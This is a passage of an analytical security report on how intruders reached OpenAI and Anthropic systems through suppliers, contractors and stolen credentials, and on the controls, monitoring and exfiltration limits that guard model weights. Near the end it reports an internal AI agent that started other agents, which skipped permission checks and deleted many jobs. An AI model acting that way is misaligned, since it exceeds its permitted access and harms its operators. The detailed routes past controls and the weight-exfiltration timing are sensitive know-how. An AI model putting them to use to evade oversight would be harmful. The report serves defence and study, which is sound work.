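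- *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports the opposite, a 52 percent fall in susceptibility within six to eight months. Its researchers accept that their design did not fully remove other explanations.

All of these studies used email, so they can't show whether training helps against the telephone callers in the recent cases.

The best argument for training is that it may produce early reports. In 36 to 55 percent of the combinations of email and group that Rozema and Davis studied, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked, although training didn't significantly raise that rate. Cloudflare trains all its staff to report anything suspicious and accepts that more than 90 percent of reports are false alarms. That policy gave its security team a warning of the attack within about a minute. The company still needed its security keys, because three employees had typed in their passwords.

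### Controls matched to attack routes

This table gives the most useful control for each attack route and the main way that control can fail. The choices are judgments based on the cases and on how each control works, since no study cited here compares all the controls.

| Attack route | Most useful control | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen password or repeated prompts | Security key or passkey | Some applications still accept a password alone |
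| Relayed login | Security key or passkey | The login page offers a code instead |
| SIM swap | No login or recovery codes by text | The help desk calls back on the stolen number |
| Call to the help desk | Callback, face check, manager's confirmation and a wait | The software lets an agent skip a step |
| Stolen session token | Device-bound session | The intruder works from the employee's own computer |
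| Stolen integration token | Limits on network address | The intruder sends requests through the supplier's servers |
| Application authorised by an employee | Approval by a few administrators | A caller deceives one of them |
| Remote control of a computer | Ban on unapproved remote-access programs | The intruder uses an approved one |
| Bribed employee | Limits on how many records each person can open | The employee chooses a few valuable records |

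## Incidents at AI companies that began with people, suppliers or credentials

Five incidents between November 2025 and October 2026 at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, show how these routes work against AI developers. Each time, the intruders got in through something another organisation supplied, such as an analytics service, a contractor's login or free software. Security researchers carried out two of the intrusions to find and report weaknesses. Neither company reported losing model weights.

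### Mixpanel and OpenAI's business customers

Other companies' software can use OpenAI's models through an API, and developers manage their API accounts on an OpenAI website. Until November 2025, the analytics company Mixpanel recorded how people used that site. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel discovered on 9 November that an attacker had got into part of its systems and exported a set of customer data.

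Accounts of the breach usually attribute it to phishing by text message, the method intruders used against Twilio and Cloudflare in 2022. OpenAI did not confirm this in its statement or describe another way in, so the case shows what a supplier can lose more clearly than it shows how the attacker got in.

The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and the ID numbers of users and their organisations. It did not include passwords, API keys, session tokens, payment details or anything people had typed to a model. OpenAI first described the people affected as API users. On 19 December it added a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent questions to its help centre or logged in to the developer site. It said it had notified them at the same time as the API users.

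A list like this is most useful for impersonation. A developer might well believe an email that quotes her organisation's ID number and asks her to replace an API key. OpenAI warned customers about such messages and told them it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat. That rule is easier to follow than advice to watch for suspicious messages, because the developer doesn't have to judge whether an email looks genuine.

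OpenAI published its statement on 26 November, 17 days after Mixpanel discovered the intrusion, so the warning came late for anyone the attacker had already written to. OpenAI knew earlier that Mixpanel was investigating, but it could not tell which customers to warn until Mixpanel gave it the affected data on 25 November.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for them. Sending a supplier less data helps even if the supplier doesn't meet those requirements. An analytics service can count visits using a random number for each visitor. If Mixpanel had held only those numbers, without names and email addresses, the stolen data would have been of little use for phishing.

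### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) names eight companies that received it, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with about 40 other organisations. The recipients were supposed to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Mozilla had used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (2026).

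A handful of people in a private online forum got access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of the announcement, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. SiliconANGLE adds that there were screenshots and a live demonstration. The access is therefore fairly well supported, but the explanation of how the group got it comes mainly from one anonymous person.

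That person said a member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used this member's credentials. To find the new model, the group guessed its online location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had stolen from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI.

The group learned where to look from the Mercor data and used the contractor's credentials to get access, so the data did not need to contain a working password to be useful. Companies usually respond to a supplier's breach by replacing the passwords and keys it exposed, but it can also be worth changing a naming convention that the breach revealed.

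If the habit leaves 1,000 plausible addresses, a program that tries one a second would get through them all in less than 17 minutes. If the address contained 64 random bits, a program making 1,000 guesses a second would need about 290 million years on average. But anyone who knew the address could still pass it on, so it is better to check whether each user may open each model. The reported route suggests that the contractor's credentials gave more access than the work required, or that there was no such check.

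MFA would probably not have helped if the forum member shared his access willingly, and nobody has reported that anyone deceived or bribed him.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. This is less reassuring than it would be after an ordinary breach, because the group could use the restricted model from within the vendor's environment. No report suggests that the group went beyond using the model and copied its weights. The claim that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models comes only from Bloomberg's source.

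The group used Mythos regularly but avoided cyberattacks, reportedly so that Anthropic would not notice. A company that watches only for dangerous requests would miss such users, since their requests look like anyone else's. It would be more likely to catch them if it compared the people using the model with its list of approved users.

David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. This is a good argument against relying on a restricted release to keep unauthorized users away from a model for long. Lindner also said that China must already have the model if a random forum did, but this was a guess about what a capable state could do, and he gave no evidence that China had obtained it.

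### The poisoned TanStack packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made code downloaded from public libraries such as npm. On 11 May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP released 84 malicious files across 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a popular set of tools for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that attackers compromised more than 170 packages from several sources that day in the same campaign.

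According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*, TeamPCP's code took over the machine that builds TanStack's releases during a release, and TanStack's own system then published the resulting package. TeamPCP therefore did not need a TanStack developer's npm password, and a programmer who checked where the package came from would have found nothing wrong.

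Malware from the TanStack supply chain attack reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the attack, the intruders then accessed some of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could open and took a limited amount of credential material. OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached customer data or production systems, taken other code or used the stolen credentials. An outside forensic firm took part in the investigation, but the published findings are OpenAI's own.

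The affected repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to show that its apps are genuine. After the 2022 Nvidia breach, criminals used stolen certificates like these to sign malware. OpenAI found no sign that its own had been used this way, but it replaced them anyway, so everyone using its Mac apps had to update them by 12 June.

Cancelling the old certificate immediately would have protected better against forgers, but macOS might then have blocked users who were installing the genuine apps or opening them for the first time. OpenAI chose to wait a month. Meanwhile, it arranged for Apple's system to refuse approval to any new app signed with the old certificate, so a Mac would block a fake unless its owner deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI also promised to cancel the certificate sooner if it saw misuse. This seems a reasonable compromise, since the remaining risk fell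 on people who ignore such warnings.

OpenAI isolated the two devices, ended user sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. Replacing every credential removes the need to determine which ones the intruders copied. Cloudflare also tried to replace all its affected credentials after the 2023 Okta breach, but it missed four.

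OpenAI had begun setting its computers to block newly released package versions, which gives the wider community time to find malware in them. This setting would have prevented the download, but the two devices did not yet have it, although OpenAI had sped up the rollout after an earlier supply chain attack. For example, a company that has protected 95 percent of its 2,000 programmers' machines still has 100 on which a bad download can succeed. The setting also delays urgent security fixes, so somebody has to be able to make exceptions.

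### Hacktron's route from a forum to OpenAI's code

In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, exploited software flaws to obtain OpenAI employees' login tokens. They describe the intrusion in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), and it reached a wider audience in September through reports such as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

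OpenAI's help forum runs on Discourse, forum software whose maker also hosts the site, and people sign in with their OpenAI accounts. On 23 July the researchers found that Discourse passed certain uploaded images to a component with a known type of memory flaw. The component's developers had fixed the flaw the year before, but the version Discourse used didn't include the fix. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude look for a way to exploit it. 中新经纬's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the first attempts failed. Anthropic then released a newer model, Opus 5, which succeeded by the next day.

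By taking control of the forum's server, the researchers obtained the tokens of people who had signed in. To their surprise, these tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. Under single sign-on, the confirmation that an identity provider sends to one application should not work at any other. A mistake in OpenAI's login system removed that restriction, so breaking into the help forum also gave the researchers access to employees' work accounts.

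One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code on GitHub. The researchers used that connection to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main internal repository, as proof that they could reach it. The whole intrusion took less than 72 hours. The employees had only signed in to their own company's forum, and a security key would not have protected them because the theft happened after login.

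An AI assistant connected to many applications can be a more valuable target than any one of them. rootxharsh and colleagues point out that people also connect ChatGPT and Codex to email and Slack, although they did not test how much access those connections would have given them. A company can reduce the danger by letting the assistant read only the repositories an employee needs for her current work, and by requiring a fresh login before it proposes changes.

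Nobody at OpenAI accepted the proposed change. People familiar with the company told the *Journal* that the repository holds secrets about how OpenAI makes its models faster and more efficient, but should not hold model weights. OpenAI's review found "limited" reading of code changes in private repositories and of information about them. The researchers say they avoided learning anything sensitive and stopped once they had proved their access. These accounts can both be true, since it is hard to propose a change to a repository without seeing some of it.

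The intrusion was only partly authorised. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 through its bug bounty programme, but said that the programme explicitly excluded tests on the Discourse-hosted forum and that the payment covered only the fault on OpenAI's side. The researchers sent their first report between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on 25 July and entered employee accounts that afternoon, when OpenAI already had the information it needed to fix the problem. Although a demonstration is more persuasive than a warning, this timing made the intrusion harder to justify.

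OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse told the *Journal* that it fixed the fault on 25 July, the day it heard about it, but rootxharsh and colleagues date the fix to 27 July and the public advisory to 28 July. The two dates for the fix may refer to different steps, such as protecting the sites Discourse hosts and preparing an update for everyone else. Discourse also began running image processing in isolation, so that a similar flaw would expose less. According to 中新经纬, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that a security audit had found "serious problems" and that the company had fixed them.

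### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

Three months later another firm, Cathedral, took a similar route into Anthropic. Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in other companies' software for administration, sales, HR and IT. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders test its systems.

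Cathedral's draft report, which the *Washington Post* reviewed, lists data its agents reached, including meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It said these systems held some business contact details for customers and partners and basic user account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Post*'s story. Anthropic also said that the agents did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

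Even without those, the data would help someone plan a deceptive phone call. Slack conversations are full of internal terms like those that made the Odido caller convincing, and HR records could help a caller answer a help desk's questions.

Anthropic objected to much of Cathedral's account. It said the researchers had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had turned to business software only after giving up. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us." The spokesperson added that Anthropic had cut off the access the same day and had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security, breaking some of the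 programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

Cathedral and Anthropic may both be right about the time, if Cathedral's 12 hours began when it turned to the business software. In that case Anthropic's objection suggests that its own code was well protected, but also supports Cathedral's main point that the suppliers were the easier way in. The claim about monitoring is harder to assess, because Anthropic said it had noticed "some" of the activity without establishing how much it missed. Nobody outside the two companies has settled whether Cathedral broke the rules.

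Both companies had reasons to present the episode as they did. Cathedral sells AI security tools and has raised $160 million from investors, and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the *Post*'s request. He said the researchers had found a significant problem, connecting outside applications to company systems is difficult for everyone, and Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

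Anthropic informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. Cathedral says it notified the suppliers but has not named them publicly. Keeping the names secret protects other companies that use the same products while the suppliers work on a fix, but a customer whose supplier stays silent has no way of knowing it should check its own records.

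### Phishing and a bugged conference room

In May 2024 a Chinese-speaking group emailed fewer than 10 people tied to one leading US AI organisation, hoping to install malware on their devices. The emails were about AI and came from a free account. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), which reported the campaign based on research by the security company Proofpoint, did not identify the organisation.

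Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes a phishing campaign against AI policy experts by TA419, a group that Proofpoint considers aligned with China. The campaign took place in July 2026, although much of the coverage appeared in October. The group posed as economists and AI experts, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials*, reports that it also impersonated an Anthropic employee.

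The emails proposed working together on AI and later led the recipients to pages that steal passwords, according to Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026). The attackers wanted access to Microsoft 365 accounts, which usually include email and documents. Fewer than 10 people at a handful of organisations received the emails. In *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*, Mascellino (2026) describes the targets as US policy insiders.

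An attacker who proposes a collaboration has a plausible reason to write and, a few messages later, to send a link. Average click rates from mass phishing tests are a poor guide to how often messages tailored to a few people succeed. A passkey would not work on a fake login page, however convincing the messages were. The recipient could also check with the supposed sender by writing to an address found independently.

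Attacks on policy experts could also put staff at AI companies at risk, because an attacker who controls an expert's mailbox could continue the expert's conversations with them from the real address. Attackers also target the companies' customers directly. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a phishing campaign from 20 to 22 April that imitated Anthropic's services to steal credentials and access tokens from Claude users.

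One alleged case involved no login. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a man accused of planting a recording device in a conference room used by OpenAI's executives. The charge is unproven. Tangermann describes the man as a Saudi national, and 凤凰网 describes him as an OpenAI employee.

### How far the public cases can be trusted as a guide

These cases are not a representative sample of attacks on AI companies. The five main incidents all concern OpenAI or Anthropic, and each became public for a reason largely unrelated to its importance. OpenAI had to warn customers about Mixpanel and ask Mac users to update their apps. Somebody showed the Mythos access to a reporter, and the two security firms had an interest in publicising their work. Nobody would have a similar reason to disclose an intrusion by a spy who signed in with a valid password and copied some files.

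None of the five incidents began with an intruder deceiving an AI lab's help desk, but this is weak evidence that the labs' help desks are any safer than Clorox's or Transport for London's. Even if the five were a random sample, a method behind one in five incidents would be absent from the sample about a third of the time (0.8^5, or 33 percent). The closest parallel is the June 2025 call that tricked an employee of Google, which also builds leading AI models.

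| Incident | Route in | What the intruder reached | What stayed out of reach | Who says so | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | An analytics supplier, reportedly through text-message phishing | Names, email addresses and account IDs | Passwords, API keys and conversations | OpenAI, which does not give the route | OpenAI dropped Mixpanel and reviewed other suppliers |
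| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor's credentials and a guessed address | Use of a restricted model | Anthropic's own systems, as far as it could tell | An anonymous source for the route; Anthropic for the limits | Anthropic opened an investigation |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Malicious packages on two employees' devices | Credentials in some code repositories | Customer data and production systems | OpenAI | OpenAI replaced credentials and app certificates |
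| Hacktron, July 2026 | A flaw at the forum host and a fault in OpenAI's login system | Employee accounts and an internal code repository | Model weights, which the repository reportedly does not hold | Hacktron, OpenAI and people familiar with the code | OpenAI and Discourse fixed the flaws |
| Cathedral, October 2026 | Flaws in suppliers' business software | Sales, HR and IT data, and Slack messages | Source code, model weights and customers' conversations | Cathedral for the Slack messages; Anthropic for the limits | Anthropic switched the software off until suppliers had fixed it |

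## Could a stolen identity reach a model's weights?

An intruder who takes over an ordinary employee's account at an AI company can probably read some research secrets and may be able to use a restricted model. Copying a model's weights should be much harder, because the company can keep them on servers that most employees never need to log in to. How much harder depends on the controls between the account and those servers.

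### What an ordinary account exposes

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The company can't disable that copy the way it can disable a stolen password.

Research secrets are the methods that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, cites evidence that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival that stole a year's improvements could therefore, in principle, train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power. It would still need chips, data and engineers, but it could apply the methods to every later model too, so they may be worth more than any single set of weights.

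These secrets are hard to lock away because they are spread across code, documents, chat and people's memories, and some of the most valuable can be conveyed in a few sentences. Engineers need access to some of this material to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a company's own AI tools can widen access, since a coding assistant that reads the whole codebase may reveal information to a user who isn't cleared to see it. An intruder with an engineer's account could ask the assistant for information instead of searching the company's code and chat for it, as Lapsus$ had to do with its victims.

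Using a restricted model may take only an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights. This may be the forum case from the previous section, since both involve contractors, the same model and the same month.

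Many people outside an AI company can have this kind of access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's own report, says that about 50,000 people gave feedback on Anthropic's models through vendors between May 2025 and April 2026. Only the vendors had vetted them. If one in 1,000 of these people would misuse or sell their access, that would be 50 people.

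### From a captured account to a copy of the weights

Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* lists ten notable controls on the company's weights. Anthropic (2026) also keeps online the more detailed plans it published in October 2024, which it called non-binding. Under these controls, an intruder who had taken over an engineer's everyday account would still have to get past five obstacles:

1. He needs an account with permission to reach the weights. The 2024 plans would end permanent high-level access to them. An employee would get temporary permission after using a hardware key, giving a reason and obtaining a colleague's approval. Privileged cloud accounts now also have to log in again every hour.
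2. He needs an approved computer. Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights, so his own laptop won't work. Employees' devices run only approved software, which also makes it harder to take control of the engineer's laptop from a distance.
3. A second employee has to approve his request.
4. He has to copy the file out of a restricted system. The 2024 plans included research tools that let staff work with a model without direct access to its weights. Anthropic also blocks attempts to write weights to outside storage, and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even if the credentials are valid.
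5. He has to send the data out of the company, past a limit on how fast data can leave.

The 2024 plans also included decoy files that look like weights. No honest employee has a reason to open one, so anyone who does sets off a reliable alarm.

The second employee's approval is probably the easiest of these controls to weaken by accident. Anthropic has seen this happen with its coding agent. Employees are asked to approve many of the agent's commands before they run, and Anthropic reports that this review seems weak against even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command. Employees probably stop looking closely because nearly every command is harmless. The same could happen with requests for weights if a team makes dozens a day. An intruder could also message the approver from the engineer's real chat account. The approver should therefore speak to the engineer directly and check the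 request against the team's planned work.

A more serious danger is that several controls may depend on the same administrators. In 2023 Okta warned of callers who persuaded help desks to reset the second factors of customers' most powerful administrators. An intruder with such an account at an AI company might be able to get past three of the five obstacles at once by giving the engineer's account more permissions, approving his own laptop and taking over a second employee's account to approve the request. A company can reduce this risk by having different people manage logins, devices and access to weights, so that no single account can change all three.

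An employee who loses a hardware key needs a way to regain access, and none of Anthropic's ten published controls covers account recovery. The company may well have a strict procedure that it prefers not to describe, but outsiders can't tell whether a convincing caller could get a new key registered.

### How long the copying takes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 4.4 hours. If the company limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, sending it takes about 23 days.

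The file's size offers little protection without such a limit. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken one terabyte from Nvidia in 2022, which is half the size of this model.

The limit gives defenders more time to notice the copying. If the security team has a 20 percent chance of detecting the intruder each day, it has about a 4 percent chance of doing so during a 4.4-hour copy and more than a 99 percent chance during a 23-day copy. The intruders at Transport for London had access for four days. At 1 megabyte per second, an intruder with that much time could copy about 346 gigabytes, or 17 percent of the model.

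The limit also makes other controls more useful. An intruder who had to log in again every hour would need more than 550 logins, each with the hardware key, to finish a 23-day copy. He could avoid this by leaving a program running inside the system, but he would first have to get unapproved software to run there.

An intruder can shorten the copy by compressing the weights or choosing a smaller model. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two usually costs a model some accuracy, but it cuts the file to a quarter of its size. The table uses the same 20 percent daily chance of discovery:

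| Model | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabyte per second | Chance of discovery at the slower speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 23 days | 99% |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 5.8 days | 73% |
| 100 billion parameters, half a byte each | 50 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 14 hours | 12% |

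A limit that protects a company's largest model may therefore do little to protect a small one, which could still be valuable. Compression gives defenders another chance to stop the theft, because the intruder has to process the whole file inside the restricted system before sending it.

The limit has to apply to the total data leaving the system. An intruder who finds ten separate connections, each allowed 1 megabyte per second, can finish the 2-terabyte copy in 2.3 days. A tight overall limit is practical for a system that only sends text, since 1 megabyte can carry roughly 250,000 short words or pieces of words. Images and video need far more data. The company also has to make an exception when it occasionally moves weights to new data centres, and an intruder could request one too.

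A limit like this gives research secrets almost no protection. At 1 megabyte per second, the 37 gigabytes of Microsoft source code that Lapsus$ released would take about 10 hours to send, and a page of notes on a training method would take a fraction of a second.

### Which attackers the protections cover

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced the scale that much of this debate uses. It identifies 38 ways to attack weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company of one of the co-authors. It also sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level to match each one:

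| Security level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
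| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion |

Lapsus$ had about as many known members as a class 3 group, but getting in can take much less than that. In the 2026 study, experts judged social engineering and the use of exposed credentials feasible even for amateurs. Those ratings concern the theft of research secrets, and they are the informed opinion of only 20 experts, not a measured success rate. Even the second level requires companies to keep weights on servers and off laptops, which removes many of the easier routes to them.

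Anthropic says its current protections, which it calls ASL-3, should stop most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal groups and corporate spies. They don't cover state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Until May 2025, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded from coverage were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised.

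RAND's third level covers a disgruntled senior researcher, but Anthropic's protections don't, so Anthropic aims lower on this point. This gap also matters for stolen identities. A criminal who takes over such a researcher's account is an outsider, so the protections should cover him, but once logged in he looks like the insider they exclude. The main difference left is that he lacks the researcher's laptop and hardware key, so stopping him depends mostly on the controls on devices and keys. If he pays the researcher to help, as Lapsus$ offered to do at other companies, even that difference disappears.

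It is also unclear whose employees count as insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post on an online forum, argues that the word normally means people who work at Anthropic. On that reading, staff at Amazon and Google, which provide Anthropic's computing power, are not insiders, and Anthropic has to protect its weights against any who go rogue. The February definition describes an insider's access but not their employer. A company that relies on contractors should settle this, because otherwise there could be no plan that covers a contractor's stolen account.

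Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a higher goal for the industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth level, for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach this level alone. It argues that if careful developers paused to improve their defences while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This may be true of pausing development, but it is a weaker reason to delay better security, because a company can add much of that security while it keeps working.

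In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company said that no leading AI developer, itself included, could stop skilled insiders or states with new chains of software exploits. It listed the same ten controls but blacked out caveats on six of them, without indicating which six. The secrecy is reasonable because publishing the weaknesses would help attackers, but it means outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work.

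Anthropic also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive to anyone who wants a model without its safeguards, as the company checks customers more carefully and makes it harder to train a copy from the model's answers. More data centres, run by providers with uneven security, will also give thieves more places to try.

### Whether past break-ins show that AI companies are exposed

Small groups with teenage members used inexpensive methods to get into Okta's support tools, Uber, Nvidia and Microsoft. These breaches are much stronger evidence that such groups could take over employee accounts than that they could steal a model's weights.

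AI companies use the same kinds of identity providers, chat programs and outside suppliers as the earlier victims. They have also grown quickly, which makes impersonation easier. A help-desk agent is less likely to know a caller who joined last month, and the caller's manager may be new too. A growing company also handles many genuine requests for new phones, laptops and permissions, so a false one stands out less. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that suppliers and contractors can expose internal systems or restricted models.

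But the earlier groups mostly stole data that many employees need. Programmers have to read source code to change it, so one account may give access to much of it, as Lapsus$ found at Microsoft. Very few employees need a copy of a model's weights, and most can work with a model on a remote server. A company that lets every researcher download weights loses this advantage, and its weights are about as exposed as its code.

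The published cases also leave out most failures, because companies don't issue breach notices when a caller gives up. We therefore can't work out how often such attacks succeed from the number of successful ones, and we should be less confident that any one attempt would work. But a company that faces many attempts may still be at high risk. If a campaign has a 5 percent chance of capturing an employee's account, 20 independent campaigns have a 64 percent chance of capturing at least one.

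The chance that an intruder with a stolen account reaches the weights depends on whether the later controls can fail together. Suppose four controls stand between the account and the weights, and each stops nine intruders in ten. If they work independently, the 20 campaigns have about a 0.01 percent chance of reaching the weights. If one captured account in 20 belongs to an administrator who can switch off three of the four controls, the chance rises to about 0.5 percent, roughly 50 times higher. These numbers are illustrative, but a company should probably look for shared weak points before it adds a fifth control.

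Past break-ins are therefore good evidence that a determined group will eventually get into an AI company's accounts, and probably its chat and some of its code, but weak evidence about whether it could reach the model's weights. No public case shows one of these groups trying to get past controls like those Anthropic describes. The lack of a reported theft of weights isn't very reassuring, because a company might not notice one.

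### What AI can do for the defence

AI models are now very good at finding flaws in software, and an AI audit might have found the ones that let Hacktron into OpenAI and Cathedral into Anthropic. It can also find passwords that programmers have left in code, or a login page that still accepts a weaker method than a security key. But a code audit won't show whether help-desk agents believe callers too easily, whether approvers read the requests they approve, or whether a contractor has sold his login.

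AI monitoring is more promising here because it can connect events that different people see. A help-desk agent sees a reset, the engineer sees a strange alert, and the approver sees a request for weights. A monitor with access to all three could detect that they happened within an hour of each other and suspend the account until someone has spoken to the engineer. It could also compare calls to the help desk and detect the same story being told about several employees.

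Under the policy it adopted in July 2026, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including its own models. It calls this goal "eyes on everything".

Its existing monitoring of AI agents shows how difficult that will be. In February an AI supervisor checked at least 10 percent of the coding agent's edits and commands for more than 90 percent of employees. It caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks in one test, but it raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Other models filtered and summarised the alarms, and a researcher read about 20 of the transcripts.

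The company's monitoring also had gaps. By August, one monitor checked only 0.2 percent of some internal traffic. In one incident, an employee whose AI use nobody was logging set an agent to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. An intruder who took over that employee's account might have been able to direct the same agents, and copying data would have been less noticeable than deleting it.

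Both problems are smaller if the monitor concentrates on rare and important events. The company of 10,000 employees in the earlier example would handle about 20 account recoveries each working day. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in ten, staff would have two false alarms to check each day. The same employees might log in 200,000 times a day, and wrongly flagging even one login in 1,000 would raise 200 false alarms. Resets, new second factors and requests for weights are therefore the best places to start.

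The monitor should be able to delay a reset but not grant one. If it could grant resets, callers could try to persuade a machine instead of a person, and they could practise on similar models as often as they liked.

### What US rules require

The US federal login standard covers account recovery, but it doesn't bind AI companies. State laws such as California's SB 53 require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but a company could do both without explaining how its help desk verifies a caller's identity. A proposal for federal legislation that Anthropic published in June (Anthropic, 2026) would class the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". This classification would apply after a theft and wouldn't by itself set rules for account recovery or contractors.

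The White House has preferred voluntary agreements. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

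The companies have until 31 January 2027 to establish minimum standards, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's report on a White House announcement. It is still unclear whether those standards will cover account recovery or contractors. "Internal controls" could include both, but the term could also mean little more than a safety team and written policies.

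Much will depend on what the auditors test. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. An auditor who read only the written procedure might have approved a help desk like the one Clorox describes in its lawsuit, but would have found the problem in a few minutes by phoning it and asking for a password.
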